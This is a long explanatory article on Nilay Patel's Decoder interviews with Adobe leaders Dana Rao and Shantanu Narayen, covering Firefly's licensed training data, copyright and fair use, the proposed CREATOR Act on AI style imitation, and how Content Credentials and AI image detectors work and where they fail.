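# Nilay Patel's Decoder interviews with Adobe's leaders on Firefly and Content Credentials

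## The two interviews and what they were about

Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology news site The Verge, interviewed two leaders of the software company Adobe about generative AI on his podcast, *Decoder*. The Verge published the interview with Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, as *How Adobe is managing the AI copyright dilemma* on 9 January 2024, and the one with Shantanu Narayen, then its chief executive, as *Why Adobe CEO Shantanu Narayen is confident we'll all adapt to AI* on 13 May 2024. Adobe makes Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere, which designers, photographers and film editors use every day. In March 2023 it released Firefly, an AI image generator that has since grown into a family of models. Both interviews were mainly about what such a company owes to artists, and to viewers who can no longer tell whether a picture is real.

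Patel had practised copyright law for two years, and he told Rao he quit because he thought no one would ever care about it again. He also thought the press neglected Adobe, and Narayen was one of the first people he put on his list of guests for the show.

Rao studied electrical engineering before law. He spent 11 years at Microsoft and six running Adobe's intellectual property and litigation work, and became general counsel in June 2018, according to Adobe's *Dana Rao*, a company profile. By the time of the interview he was also "chief trust officer" and managed about 700 people, half of them in cybersecurity. In July 2023 he had testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI and copyright (*Written Testimony of Dana Rao*, 2023).

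Rao and Patel spoke in December 2023, one day after Adobe and the design software company Figma called off their $20 billion merger. British and European regulators had objected that the two companies might one day compete, although Rao said Adobe had already given up on its own rival product. The merger took up much of the first half of the episode, until Rao turned the conversation to copyright. After the recording but before the episode aired, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Patel said in his introduction that the whole AI industry felt "just one bad copyright outcome away from an existential crisis".

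Narayen joined Adobe in 1998, became chief executive in 2007 and moved its customers from boxed software to subscriptions. He seldom gave long interviews. His Decoder interview took place in an election year, and he estimated that about half the world's population would go to the polls within twelve months. On the day of the recording, another group of newspapers, including the New York Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

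Rao left in 2024, and The Global Legal Post's *Photoshop-maker Adobe taps streaming platform Roku for next legal chief* reported that Louise Pentland would succeed him, with Gloria Chen filling the post in the interim. Pentland was still chief legal officer in November 2026, when she spoke to Mitchell (2026) for *Adobe pushes for global AI creator protections*. Adobe has kept the same policy under Pentland, who argued in TechRadar's *Adobe's legal chief calls for creator protection* in 2026 that AI companies that discourage artists will run out of good material to learn from. In September 2026, Adobe (2026) named Anil Chakravarthy, head of its marketing software business, to succeed Narayen as chief executive from 1 December, with Narayen moving to executive chair.

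### Why Adobe was an awkward case

Most companies that sell image generators had no artists among their earlier customers, so they gain users when people with no training can make pictures. Adobe's first customers were professionals, and Patel told Narayen that this group "actually feels under threat". The photography news site PetaPixel made the same comparison in its commentary *Adobe's CEO is Just Not on the Same Wavelength as Artists*, saying that OpenAI has no relationship with artists to worry about and Google hardly has one, while Adobe's goes back decades.

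Narayen replied that more people have stories to tell than have the skill to tell them, and that AI would bring those people in. He said users had taken up Generative Fill, a Photoshop tool that paints new content into a selected area, faster than any earlier feature in the program. That is decent evidence that Photoshop's users want AI, but it is little help in judging whether an illustrator's clients will stop paying her, as she fears.

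Besides its creative programs and PDF business, Adobe has a large business selling marketers software that stores customer data, manages campaigns and measures what visitors do on websites. Narayen said these businesses meet in a product called GenStudio. As Patel described it, an agency makes pictures for a shop, the shop's sales figures go back into Adobe's software, and at some point the AI makes new pictures by itself and targets them at particular shoppers. Narayen agreed that this was "a big part of the vision". Adobe therefore sells illustrators both Photoshop and an AI that does some of their work, and it sells their clients a system that may need less of the illustrators' time.

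### Generators, copyright and labels

An image generator starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on captioned pictures, usually many millions of them. In the common method, diffusion, a program adds random noise to a picture, the model estimates which part of the result is noise, and the program adjusts the numbers to make the next estimate slightly better. After enough rounds, the numbers capture regularities, such as what usually goes with the word "bear" or how a watercolour differs from a photograph. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, each guided by the user's prompt.

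Rao relied on this account, saying that a model learns "data about the images, not the images themselves" and that any output that copies a training picture is a bug. He offered the garbled lettering in AI pictures as proof that the model has no concept of words. Newer generators spell much better, so the example is dated, but his legal point does not depend on it.

Copyright gives the maker of a picture control over copies of it. It protects the particular expression but not ideas or styles, which is why Rao could say that no law stops a person from imitating how an artist paints. Training still raises a copyright question because a developer ordinarily has to copy pictures to train on them. In the United States, the usual defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user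 took, and the effect on the market for the original.

Patel pressed Rao on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. He said generative AI looks set to destroy the market for human creators, and that nobody knows how a court will treat that. Rao agreed that this was a danger. He thought the science favoured the AI companies, because it was unclear what, if anything, a model had copied, but that a judge's sense of fairness might favour the artists. He said it "could go either way".

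Rao thinks a person who only types "pink bear riding a bicycle" into an image generator gets no copyright in the result, because the machine chose the bear and the shade of pink. But he thinks someone who then reworks the picture in Photoshop can claim the work as their own.

The remaining terms concern provenance, the record of where a picture came from and what happened to it afterwards. Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in 2019 as a membership group to promote these records, and Rao said it had more than 2,000 members. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is the standards body, and people also use its initials for the open technical standard it publishes. "Content Credentials" refers to both the signed record that the standard defines and the label that lets a viewer read it. The record is a form of metadata, which is information stored with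 a file to describe it, whereas a watermark is a signal hidden in the picture.

The speakers used these terms more loosely. Rao said "the technology of the Content Authenticity Initiative" when he meant Content Credentials, and Narayen spoke of a watermark and a digital signature as if they were interchangeable.

### A flood of pictures

Patel raised the same worry with both men. He told Rao that generators can "flood every distribution pipe that exists with garbage" and that nobody has a way to sort it. He added that people who generate huge numbers of AI pictures will believe they own them and will send takedown demands to the platforms. Rao addressed only the ownership question, saying that output from a prompt alone carries no copyright, "and it is what it is". He then moved on to artists' styles, and the conversation did not return to distribution.

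Patel presented the point to Narayen as a business problem. Adobe's marketing software needs to track what happens to a picture after publication, and it does that best on the open web. But AI text and search-engine spam are overrunning the open web, and audiences are leaving for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, where Patel guessed that Adobe can track much less. Narayen began to talk about how creators can stand out when everybody has the same tools, but Patel interrupted to say that making things was getting easier and that distribution was "the problem we all have to solve".

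Narayen called the growth of content on the web an "explosion" and "a consequence of the access" that people now have to tools. He did not accept that AI was choking the web. He thought the platforms that last would be those that are open about how they use data and how they share money with creators. He was not very worried. The creators he talked to liked having more channels because each one showed their work to more people. They also found it harder to be noticed, which he said was an opportunity for Adobe.

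Narayen and Patel were partly talking about different things. Narayen defended the number of channels, while Patel was asking what fills them. A photographer can be glad to have five outlets and still lose her audience in every one. Neither man had figures; Narayen relied on conversations with creators, and Patel on a sense that "you can feel" the web filling up. Narayen also advised standing out, but Patel next asked what good a distinctive style is if anyone can ask a generator for a picture in it.

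### Tools built for commerce

Patel told Narayen that he worried most about another tension. He said that Narayen's own phrases, such as "content supply chain" and "content life cycle", imply that a picture exists to lead somebody towards a purchase. If the tools suit that purpose best, he argued, they will push everyone who uses them towards it. His example was the young video maker who slowly turns into a one-person advertising agency. He gave the YouTube star MrBeast as the most successful example, since MrBeast does better by advertising his own snack bars than by selling the space to anyone else.

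"We view our job as enablement," Narayen replied. He said the internet had given people with a small business or a private passion a reach they never had before, and that many of them wanted to express themselves rather than earn money. Adobe's tools served both groups, he said, and it was not the company's place to judge what people used them for. He gave the example of schoolchildren, who could add images and video to projects that now consist only of text.

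This is surely true of users, since plenty of people open Photoshop with nothing to sell, but Patel's claim was about design. A company can avoid judging its users and still make some uses easier than others through the features it builds first and the results it measures. Narayen's own examples leaned toward commercial uses. To show what AI could do for Adobe's customers, he asked why a Black Friday campaign had to begin five months ahead instead of a week before.

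The choice of his successor later gave Patel's worry some support. Stan (2026), in *Adobe picks an enterprise data leader to run Photoshop's owner*, noted that Chakravarthy made his career in marketing and data software and has never run Photoshop. She read the appointment as a turn towards the part of Adobe that generative models do not directly threaten. The appointment shows where the board expects growth, but not whether Photoshop itself now pulls artists towards advertising.

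Patel's own experience supported Narayen's argument from enablement. In both interviews he admitted to using AI Denoise, a feature of Adobe's photo editor Lightroom that removes grain from photos, "without a second's hesitation". He told Rao that it had made his old cameras useful again and that he was photographing his daughter with them. He also wondered aloud whether the results were real and whether he was lying to people. He said that when a tool feels that good, asking its users to stop and make a moral judgment is nearly impossible. He meant this as a confession, but it is also a reason to doubt any remedy that depends on users' restraint.

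### How PetaPixel received the Narayen interview

PetaPixel's coverage was fairly friendly in January, when *Adobe's Head of Legal Explains the Company's Confidence in Firefly* (2024) found interesting detail in what could have been a dry lecture from Rao. Its May commentary on Narayen was scathing. PetaPixel argued that Adobe sells photographers their tools while building a technology that could make those photographers disposable, and that nothing in Narayen's answers suggested he saw the danger. It complained that by "better" creatives he means more productive ones. It also acknowledged that some AI tools save some artists time, and that a listed company will chase revenue.

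Some of its evidence is weaker than its tone suggests. It mocked Narayen for finding "soul" in generative AI, but his sentence was about people who lack the skill to tell a story with the soul they want it to have. It also read his line about being "in the business of investing in technology" as a preference for technology over people, but he was answering Patel's question about how he places research bets. The strongest evidence came from a different interview two months earlier, when The Washington Post asked Narayen what he would say to customers who feared that Adobe wanted to replace them. He answered that creatives who use AI would potentially replace those who don't, which was unlikely to reassure artists worried about their work.

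### Adobe's three answers

Rao and Narayen had three responses to these worries. Adobe had trained Firefly on pictures it had the rights to use, not ones taken from the open web. It had asked Congress for a new federal right that would let artists sue people who use AI to imitate their style on purpose and for profit. And it was promoting Content Credentials, labels that would let anyone with something true to show prove where a picture came from. Patel mainly doubted that the labels could restore trust in images, because he did not expect the people most likely to be fooled to look at them.

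## Firefly's licensed training pictures and the proposed right against AI imitation

### What Adobe trained Firefly on

Most of the pictures used to train the first Firefly model came from Adobe Stock, where photographers and illustrators submit work for Adobe to license to customers. Rao told the Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that Adobe had used only Adobe Stock pictures, though it might later add openly licensed pictures and ones whose copyright had expired. In his written answers after the hearing, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*, he said the first model had been trained on those two kinds as well. Adobe's current FAQ for contributors lists the same three sources. Moderators screened the pictures before training to keep copyrighted and branded material out of Firefly's output. Adobe did not use work from Behance, the site it owns where professionals show their portfolios.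 Narayen said in his Decoder interview that using it "was not the agreement" with the people who post there.

Leaving out the rest of the web gave Firefly fewer pictures to learn from. Rao told Patel that this makes a model less accurate and more biased, so Adobe's researchers first had to find out whether they could build a competitive one. He thought the second version, released in autumn 2023, was better than its rivals, but he gave no measurements.

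The collection has grown a great deal since then. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) reports more than a billion images for Firefly Image Model 5. These include licensed work, a public dataset called OpenImages, private third-party collections, pictures generated by Adobe's own models, and free-to-use pictures that Adobe looked for on sites such as Flickr. Adobe says it did not use a web crawler or train on its users' work. AI Accountability Lab's *Adobe Firefly*, an outside assessment, rated the summary's quality as generally high.

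### Rao's way round the lawsuits

Rao said Adobe did not need to win a fair-use lawsuit. "We're sidestepping the whole copyright issue," he told Patel. If courts decide that developers may not copy pictures from the web for training, companies that did so may have to pay for them or rebuild their models, while Adobe can leave Firefly as it is because it licensed the training pictures. Rao added that fair use is an American rule, so a company that wins in the United States could still lose in Europe.

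In June 2023 Adobe offered to cover certain business customers' legal costs if someone sued them for copyright infringement over Firefly output. Rao saw this indemnity as a result of training Firefly on licensed pictures. He expected the promise to cost Adobe little because few people would have grounds to sue. He also thought it was worth more than a rival's promise, which might cover a customer's bills but would not prevent the lawsuit.

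The indemnity in Adobe's standard terms looks smaller than it sounded in the interview. Under the terms that took effect in April (Adobe, 2026), only team and enterprise customers on certain plans qualify, and Adobe pays at most $10,000 per output or claim, which would cover little of the cost of a copyright case. Adobe also excludes claims that arise from changes to the picture, even changes the customer makes in Adobe's own software. Rao had told Patel that people could get a copyright by reworking AI pictures in Photoshop, but customers who do this take on some of the risk themselves.

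Since 8 May 2026, Adobe has offered customers an indemnity for some output from the Google and OpenAI models in its own programs (*Creative Partner Models Overview*, 2026). Rao had explained the Firefly indemnity by saying "We know how it was trained", but Adobe did not train these models. Their cover is narrower than Firefly's. Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026) excludes trademark claims and any output that the customer should have known was likely to infringe, and Adobe tells enterprise customers that privacy and publicity claims are also excluded. This difference fits Rao's view that licensed training lowers the risk. But a company can evidently sell an indemnity without licensed training, so an indemnity is weak evidence about where a model's training pictures came from.

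None of this answers Patel's objection that generators may destroy the market for human work, a danger Rao acknowledged. Clients can use a generator instead of hiring an illustrator whether or not its developer paid for the training pictures. Within months of Firefly's launch, some Adobe Stock contributors whose pictures helped train it complained to VentureBeat about lost sales. They said Firefly made customers much less likely to buy stock pictures, and that the large number of AI images on the site was also reducing their sales.

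US courts have not settled how much this kind of harm should count. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training. William Alsup dismissed the worry about competing works, but Vince Chhabria wrote that such competition would often defeat a fair use defence if authors brought evidence of it.

### Whether the contributors agreed

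Adobe also makes a moral argument for Firefly. It says on its website that training on pictures collected from the web without permission is unfair to creators, and it promises to use only content for which it has "rights or permission".

In April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on AI-generated pictures, which Adobe had left out of its many presentations on the subject. Some came from Midjourney, a rival generator trained on pictures scraped from the internet. Contributors had uploaded the AI-generated pictures to Adobe Stock, which began accepting such pictures in 2022. By Bloomberg's count, which Entrepreneur repeated, 57 million pictures in the library, or 14% of the total, were labeled as AI-generated.

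Adobe replied that only about 5% of Firefly's training pictures were AI-generated, and that every picture submitted to Adobe Stock goes through "a rigorous moderation process" to keep out trademarks, recognisable characters and artists' names. Creative Bloq pointed out that Adobe could have excluded the AI pictures, since they were labelled. Some employees had argued against using them, but a member of the Adobe Stock team wrote on the chat service Discord that the AI pictures improved the training data.

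Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor of copyright and advertising law, told Bloomberg that the AI pictures probably did not make Firefly less safe for businesses to use. She said Adobe did not have to disclose its training data as long as it was not misleading consumers. But Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024) quotes her view that the practice undermined the idea that Firefly was different from its competitors. That seems right, because the people who uploaded Midjourney pictures agreed to Adobe's terms without any agreement from the artists whose work had been used to train Midjourney.

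Patel spoke to Rao four months before Bloomberg's report, so he could not have asked about it. The report does not come up in the published transcript of the Narayen interview, which came out a month after it. In that interview, Narayen said other companies were "not completely transparent yet about what data they use".

According to Adobe's FAQ, the material the company considered for training in the year to June 2026 still included contributors' AI-generated content. The EU summary gives no figure for AI-generated pictures from contributors because its question about synthetic data covers only pictures that the developer made or ordered.

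A dispute over human-made pictures tested the claim of consent more directly. Gerald Carter runs Diversity Photos, an archive he founded because stock libraries had few pictures of minority communities, and he signed Adobe's contributor agreement in 2018. PetaPixel's *He Tried to Stop Adobe From Training its AI* (2026) gives his side; Adobe did not respond to the site's request for comment. After Firefly appeared, Carter asked Adobe to remove his pictures from the training data and negotiate a separate licence. Adobe told him in October 2023 that the 2018 agreement already allowed training. It offered him a bonus of $1,173.93 for nearly 12,000 pictures, about ten cents each, which he refused. In 2021 he had also returned a five-figure sum to the stock agency Shutterstock, which wanted to train a model on his archive.

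Carter took the case to arbitration in June 2024 and lost every claim except negligence. He said he withdrew that claim because it would have cost him $24,000 just to have the arbitrator review whether he could afford to go on. Adobe then asked a court to confirm the award, and Carter is asking the court to throw it out.

The case depended on a phrase in Adobe's standard agreement of June 2018, which gave the company a licence to use contributors' work for several purposes, including "developing new features and services" (Adobe, 2018). Carter reads this as permission to improve the site that sold his pictures. Adobe has the stronger legal argument, because the agreement lists the phrase as a separate item alongside distributing and marketing the work. But nobody who signed in 2018 could have had an image generator in mind, and contributors can hardly have consented, in the ordinary sense,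 to a use they did not foresee. Adobe (2024) kept the phrase in its June 2024 agreement, when new contributors could at least have known what it might mean.

Adobe Stock contributors still cannot opt their content out of AI training, according to an Adobe FAQ updated in September 2026. Rao had urged Congress to support a "Do Not Train" tag, carried in Content Credentials, that would let artists keep their work out of AI training. When Senator Thom Tillis described Adobe's approach to training data as "opt-in" in a written question, Rao did not correct him.

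Adobe paid contributors its fourth yearly Firefly bonus on 17 September 2026. The bonus is discretionary, and Adobe has not committed to a fifth. The amount depends on which of a contributor's pictures Adobe considered for training and how many licences those pictures sold in the same twelve months. So if Firefly reduces a photographer's sales, it also reduces the bonus that is supposed to compensate her.

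Authors have also sued Adobe, alleging that it used pirated books to train SlimLM, a small text model that is not part of Firefly.

### Why a licensed generator can still imitate

Even if every contributor had gladly agreed, Firefly might still be able to imitate an illustrator who never sent Adobe a picture. Other people can lawfully imitate her style and upload the results. A critic quoted by Creative Bloq said that some AI pictures in Adobe Stock also carried artists' names in their metadata. A model can learn from such metadata to connect a name with a style. Photoshop users can also upload a picture and ask the AI to match its style, though Narayen said they must first declare that they have the rights to it. Users can also choose another company's model inside Adobe's programs.

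Copyright law allows all of this unless the result copies particular expression from an existing picture. Rao told Patel that this harms artists because a buyer who might have paid $10,000 for an artist's work can get something that looks just like it "for a buck".

Adobe Stock sold "Ansel Adams-style" AI images until the photographer's estate complained publicly, even though Adobe's rules forbid contributors to sell AI images made from prompts that contain other artists' names. PetaPixel's *Adobe Removes AI Images in the ‘Style of Ansel Adams’ After Complaint* (2024) reported that the estate objected to the use of Adams's name to sell products and did not treat it as a copyright issue.

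### From Rao's testimony to the CREATOR Act

Rao proposed the new right against deliberate, commercial AI imitation to the Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In his written answers he called it the Federal Anti-Impersonation Right, or FAIR. He wanted it to include statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law, so that artists would not have to prove how much money they had lost. Adobe drafted a bill and gave it to the Senate Judiciary Committee. When Patel asked what kind of law it was, Rao said it came closest to the right of publicity, which protects a person's name and likeness, with some trade dress (the protected look of a product) and some copyright.

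The proposal reached Congress as a bill on 2 June 2026, when Beth Van Duyne, a Republican, and two Democrats, Yvette Clarke and Valerie Foushee, introduced H.R. 9112. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATOR Act* (2026) would give each visual artist control over "stylistic impersonation" of their work. The term covers a still image made wholly or in material part with AI if it meets two conditions. First, the maker or the system must have set out to emulate distinctive visual characteristics that the public associates with the artist. Second, the image must reproduce a combination of those characteristics in a way likely to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, or to "affect the commercial market" for the artist's work.

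An artist can prove intent by showing that the prompt named her or her work. Sellers are liable only if they knew the picture met the definition or deliberately avoided finding out. Parody, commentary, news reporting and teaching are exempt unless the work is a commercial impersonation meant to mislead. The right lasts for the artist's life, and heirs can extend it for up to 50 years after her death.

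Under the bill, a company that offers a general-purpose generator is liable only if it both configured the system to imitate a specific artist and openly marketed it for that purpose. The company is not liable merely because the system can imitate an artist or because users do so with it. An artist also cannot sue under the bill over the training data alone.

Suppose a man types an illustrator's name into a general-purpose generator, asks for pictures in her style and sells 20 different ones as prints. If she proves her case, she can choose statutory damages of $10,000 to $100,000 per work, or $200,000 to $2 million in all. For willful violations that involve intentional targeting, the range is $50,000 to $150,000 per work, or $1 million to $3 million in all. Typing her name looks a lot like intentional targeting, so the higher range might often apply. Twenty copies of the same picture would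 count as one work. The company behind the generator normally wouldn't owe her anything, and neither would the website that hosted his shop if it took the pictures down promptly after a valid notice.

### The case against the bill

A style has no clear boundary. The sponsors tried to limit the right by excluding genres, artistic movements and commonly used styles, and by requiring traits that appear consistently in an artist's published work. These limits help with impressionism or film noir, but they don't specify how many of an illustrator's habits a picture must share with her work, or how many people must recognise those habits as hers. A young artist known only to a few art directors might fail a test that a famous one could pass easily.

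The bill is also broader in places than Rao described. He told Patel about people passing off work as someone else's for commercial gain, but under the bill an effect on the artist's market is enough, even if nobody is fooled. The definition of public distribution includes posting a picture for free, so a fan who shares an AI portrait in a living illustrator's style could face a lawsuit, although the statutory damages seem aimed at sellers.

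The Dieline's *How The CREATOR Act Does and Doesn’t Protect Creators From AI Theft* takes the artists' side and objects that the bill does not stop companies from training AI on artists' work without consent. It mentions the many pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli that users made after OpenAI released a new image feature in 2025. OpenAI would probably have owed nothing for these pictures under the bill, which does not make the provider of a general-purpose system liable just because a user chooses to imitate an artist.

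Going to court is expensive, and the bill's remedies do not include lawyers' fees for an artist who wins, though they do for a seller harmed by a knowingly false takedown notice. High statutory damages partly offset this, but only if the defendant can pay, and someone who sells imitations for a dollar each may not be able to. For most artists, the takedown notice would probably be more useful than a lawsuit.

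Artists could also sign the right away, because the bill lets them transfer it by written agreement. Carter's experience suggests that a stock library or publisher could put a transfer clause in its standard contract, and that artists who needed the work would sign. On a literal reading of the bill, an illustrator who signed might need permission from the right's new owner to sell AI-assisted pictures in her own style.

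Adobe would gain from the bill in more than one way. It makes a general-purpose generator, so the bill's shield would protect it along with the rivals whose training methods it calls unfair. In his written answers, Rao presents the right as half of a bargain in which artists can act against imitators while AI companies keep access to data "through fair use or other means". He also told the Senate that Adobe was testing a service that would let customers pay to generate pictures in a participating artist's style. That service would be worth more if unlicensed imitation were illegal. These interests help to explain why the bill puts the blame on users, though they don't make the right a bad idea.

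Supporters of the proposed right answer that artists have no other protection. Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026) argues that one prompt can now produce mass imitations in seconds at no cost, and that the law has had no remedy for them. In a press release from Rep. Beth Van Duyne's office, Pentland said that no existing framework can defend against AI imitation of style. In the same release, one of the sponsors described the effort as putting "people over Big Tech", which is hard to reconcile with the shield for AI companies.

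The US Copyright Office had considered the same question in July 2024, in the first part of its report on copyright and AI, and advised against protecting style for now. It took the artists' worries seriously and thought they should have remedies, but it pointed to existing laws, such as those against passing off, and saw policy reasons not to turn a style into something like property. It left room to reconsider if those laws proved inadequate. The Office has the better argument where a seller trades on an artist's name, as in the Ansel Adams case, but Pentland's argument is stronger where the seller names the artist only in the prompt and buyers know that she did not make the picture.

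LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) showed that the bill was still with the House Judiciary Committee in mid-June 2026, with no action since it was introduced and referred there on the same day. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Protection for a person's likeness, which Rao also suggested in 2023, has advanced further in Congress. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported in June that a bill against unlicensed AI images of real people had cleared that committee. Galindo's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still debating that act, which covers such replicas, when the head of a Hollywood talent agency urged them in November to pass it.

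## How Content Credentials are attached to a picture and where they are lost

Adobe first tried to fight fake pictures by detecting them. Rao told Patel he had asked the company's image scientists for a tool to warn people about deepfakes, and they came back with "probably 60 percent accuracy". He thought that was too low for consumers and that detection would always be very difficult, so he decided instead to give honest people with important news a way to prove it. He called doubt "more dangerous than the deepfake" because he feared that people who know how easy faking is would stop believing real pictures.

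### How good detection is now

Some detectors now do far better than 60%. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial detectors on 100 deliberately difficult pictures, 79 of them fake. The best detector was right 96% of the time and the worst 41%. Three of the five scored below the 79% that a program would get by labelling every picture fake. Those three never labelled a real picture fake, but they missed 65% to 75% of the fakes.

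Detectors of AI-generated images have trouble with new generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that a detector called B-Free was 99% accurate on early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion but 72% accurate on OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2. Seven ready-made detectors scored between 49% and 75% on GPT-Image-2.

Ordinary handling of a file makes detection even harder. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on real and generated pictures that had been through chains of compression, blurring, resizing and other changes. On the hardest set, the best ready-made specialist detector scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on the researchers' own pictures reached 0.75. Much of the loss came from detectors flagging real photographs as fake. Rao's 60% is therefore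 out of date for the best tools on clean files, but still close for a much-copied picture from an unfamiliar generator.

False alarms matter most for Rao's argument about doubt. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), a study by the news-rating company NewsGuard, found that five popular detectors classified 15 genuine photographs connected with the war in Iran as AI-made 13% of the time. Two of the tools made no such mistakes but were the worst at spotting photographs that AI had altered to change their meaning. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) also found that most detectors missed AI edits to real pictures. During the war, people on X posted a detector's 96.9% "AI" score as proof that a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was fake and that he was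 dead.

### One photograph from camera to reader

Rao explained his alternative with an imaginary news picture of President Biden meeting Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A photographer takes it with a Leica, edits it in Photoshop and gets it published on The Wall Street Journal's website. A reader who doubts the meeting took place clicks an icon and sees the picture's history. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out what the equipment has to do in this process.

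The camera first writes a set of statements about the picture, which describe the camera, include a thumbnail, and can include the time and place. It also calculates a hash of the file, a short string of characters derived from the file's bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash. The camera adds this hash to its statements, then hashes the statements and lists the results in a summary called the claim. It signs the claim and stores the statements, claim and signature together inside the JPEG. This package is a Content Credential, known technically as a manifest.

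The camera uses a private key to calculate a signature from the claim, and anyone can check that signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate with the manifest. If a forger swaps Zelenskyy's face for another, the picture no longer matches its hash. If the forger then writes in the new hash, the claim changes and the signature no longer matches it. The forger can't make a new signature without the camera's private key.

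A forger could still sign the fake with his own key. To guard against this, the C2PA keeps a Trust List of organisations that issue certificates for approved hardware and software. Checking tools can then distinguish these issuers' certificates from one the forger made himself. The signer is usually a device or program, so the signature doesn't identify the photographer, but she can add her name as another statement.

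When she opens the file in Photoshop, the program starts a second manifest that refers back to the camera's. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), the new manifest begins with an "opened" entry and then lists the edits. If a generative tool changed something, the entry carries a standard code for AI content, and the software can also mark which part of the picture changed. Photoshop then hashes the edited picture and signs the new claim. The camera's manifest stays in the file as history, but the picture the reader sees has to match the new hash.

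The photographer may have good reason to hide where she took the picture. The specification lets software remove statements such as the location from an earlier manifest, but not the list of edits. The new manifest must record the removal.

A newspaper's website can break the credentials because sites routinely shrink and compress pictures. This changes the bytes, so the hash no longer matches unless the newspaper's software adds a signed manifest of its own. *C2PA content credentials*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports a July 2026 check of 6,845 images, mostly from news sites. Only 15 had manifests, and four of those were on the IPTC's own site. One of the 15 manifests was broken because the file had changed after signing. The signers were OpenAI, Adobe, Canva and the IPTC. None of them makes cameras, though a file signed by Adobe may contain an older record from a camera.

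If the manifest reaches the reader, her software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and certificate, and shows the picture's history. Rao particularly liked a checking site with a slider between the published picture and the original, which he said let people see "the base image of reality".

A screenshot loses the manifest. As a backup, the specification allows an invisible watermark containing an identifier, which software can use to find a stored copy of the manifest online. Software can also search with a fingerprint, a description calculated from how the picture looks, which can survive resizing. Neither method works unless somebody stored the manifest beforehand. Both are meant to tolerate changes to the picture, so they can't show that it is unchanged, and the specification doesn't let them replace the hash. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a reviewer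 has a concrete reason to investigate if a picture's watermark and its signed history disagree.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nothing the signature protects has changed since. It doesn't show that the scene was real. A photographer can sign a picture of actors in borrowed uniforms, or of a fake displayed on a good screen, and every check will pass. The C2PA's specification rules out judging whether a history is good or bad, and an explanatory paper by C2PA (2025) describes Content Credentials as "not a cure-all for misinformation".

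*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of the Content Credentials standard, found that the standard did not meet its own security goals. It doesn't require checking tools to find out whether a camera maker has cancelled a certificate. After Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image, Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid.

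The researchers also found that an attacker could replace the trusted timestamp without detection. They changed the location recorded in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without breaking the signature, because the phone leaves the location out of the hash. The standard allows such omissions so that people can delete private details later. Signed files can also stop passing checks as they age. A picture from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it.

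Golaszewski and colleagues call the C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. This matters for Rao's plan because he wanted Content Credentials above all for important news. A government might well forge the history of a picture of a massacre, though few people would bother to do so for a picture of a cat. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification include some of the changes the researchers suggested, but they say version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

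### What is a photo?

Signing protects whatever image the camera produces, and Patel asked whether that image was still a photograph. His example was Best Take, a Google Pixel feature that combines several shots of a group into one picture in which everybody looks at the camera. He asked Rao whether the result was true.

Rao avoided the question at first. He said Content Credentials were for someone who needs people to believe that something happened, such as a volcano erupting in Iceland. He said that person should use little AI when taking the picture, but could edit it afterwards because viewers could see the original. He called this "a dial of trust". A picture taken on a Leica with no AI, with the photographer's name, the date and the place attached, would be at the top. A picture of his cat for Instagram could be much lower on the dial.

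When Patel asked again, Rao gave a definition. He said a picture that fails to "accurately capture the reality of the moment" is not a photo. A Best Take picture fails that test, because there was no moment when everyone was looking at the camera. But a minute or two later, after Patel said he had doubts about AI Denoise, Rao backed away from this definition. He said that people see different shades of blue and that a shared visual reality is "kind of fictional". He then called Patel's composite "a version of reality that I would believe is accurate".

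Both answers are reasonable, but they address different questions. The composite accurately shows who was at the party, but it misrepresents a particular instant. In a family album, who was there is usually what matters, while in a picture of a summit, who was looking at whom might be the story.

The dial partly solves this problem for Rao. If the record states that software combined several frames, viewers can decide whether they mind without having to agree on what a photo is. But somebody still has to decide what goes into the record. A phone may combine frames before it writes its first manifest, and Rao's slider would then present the composite as the original. The C2PA's codes also involve a judgment. One of them covers any "augmentation, correction or enhancement" by a generative model, which could put a cleaned-up night sky in the same category as an invented crowd unless the record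 gives more detail.

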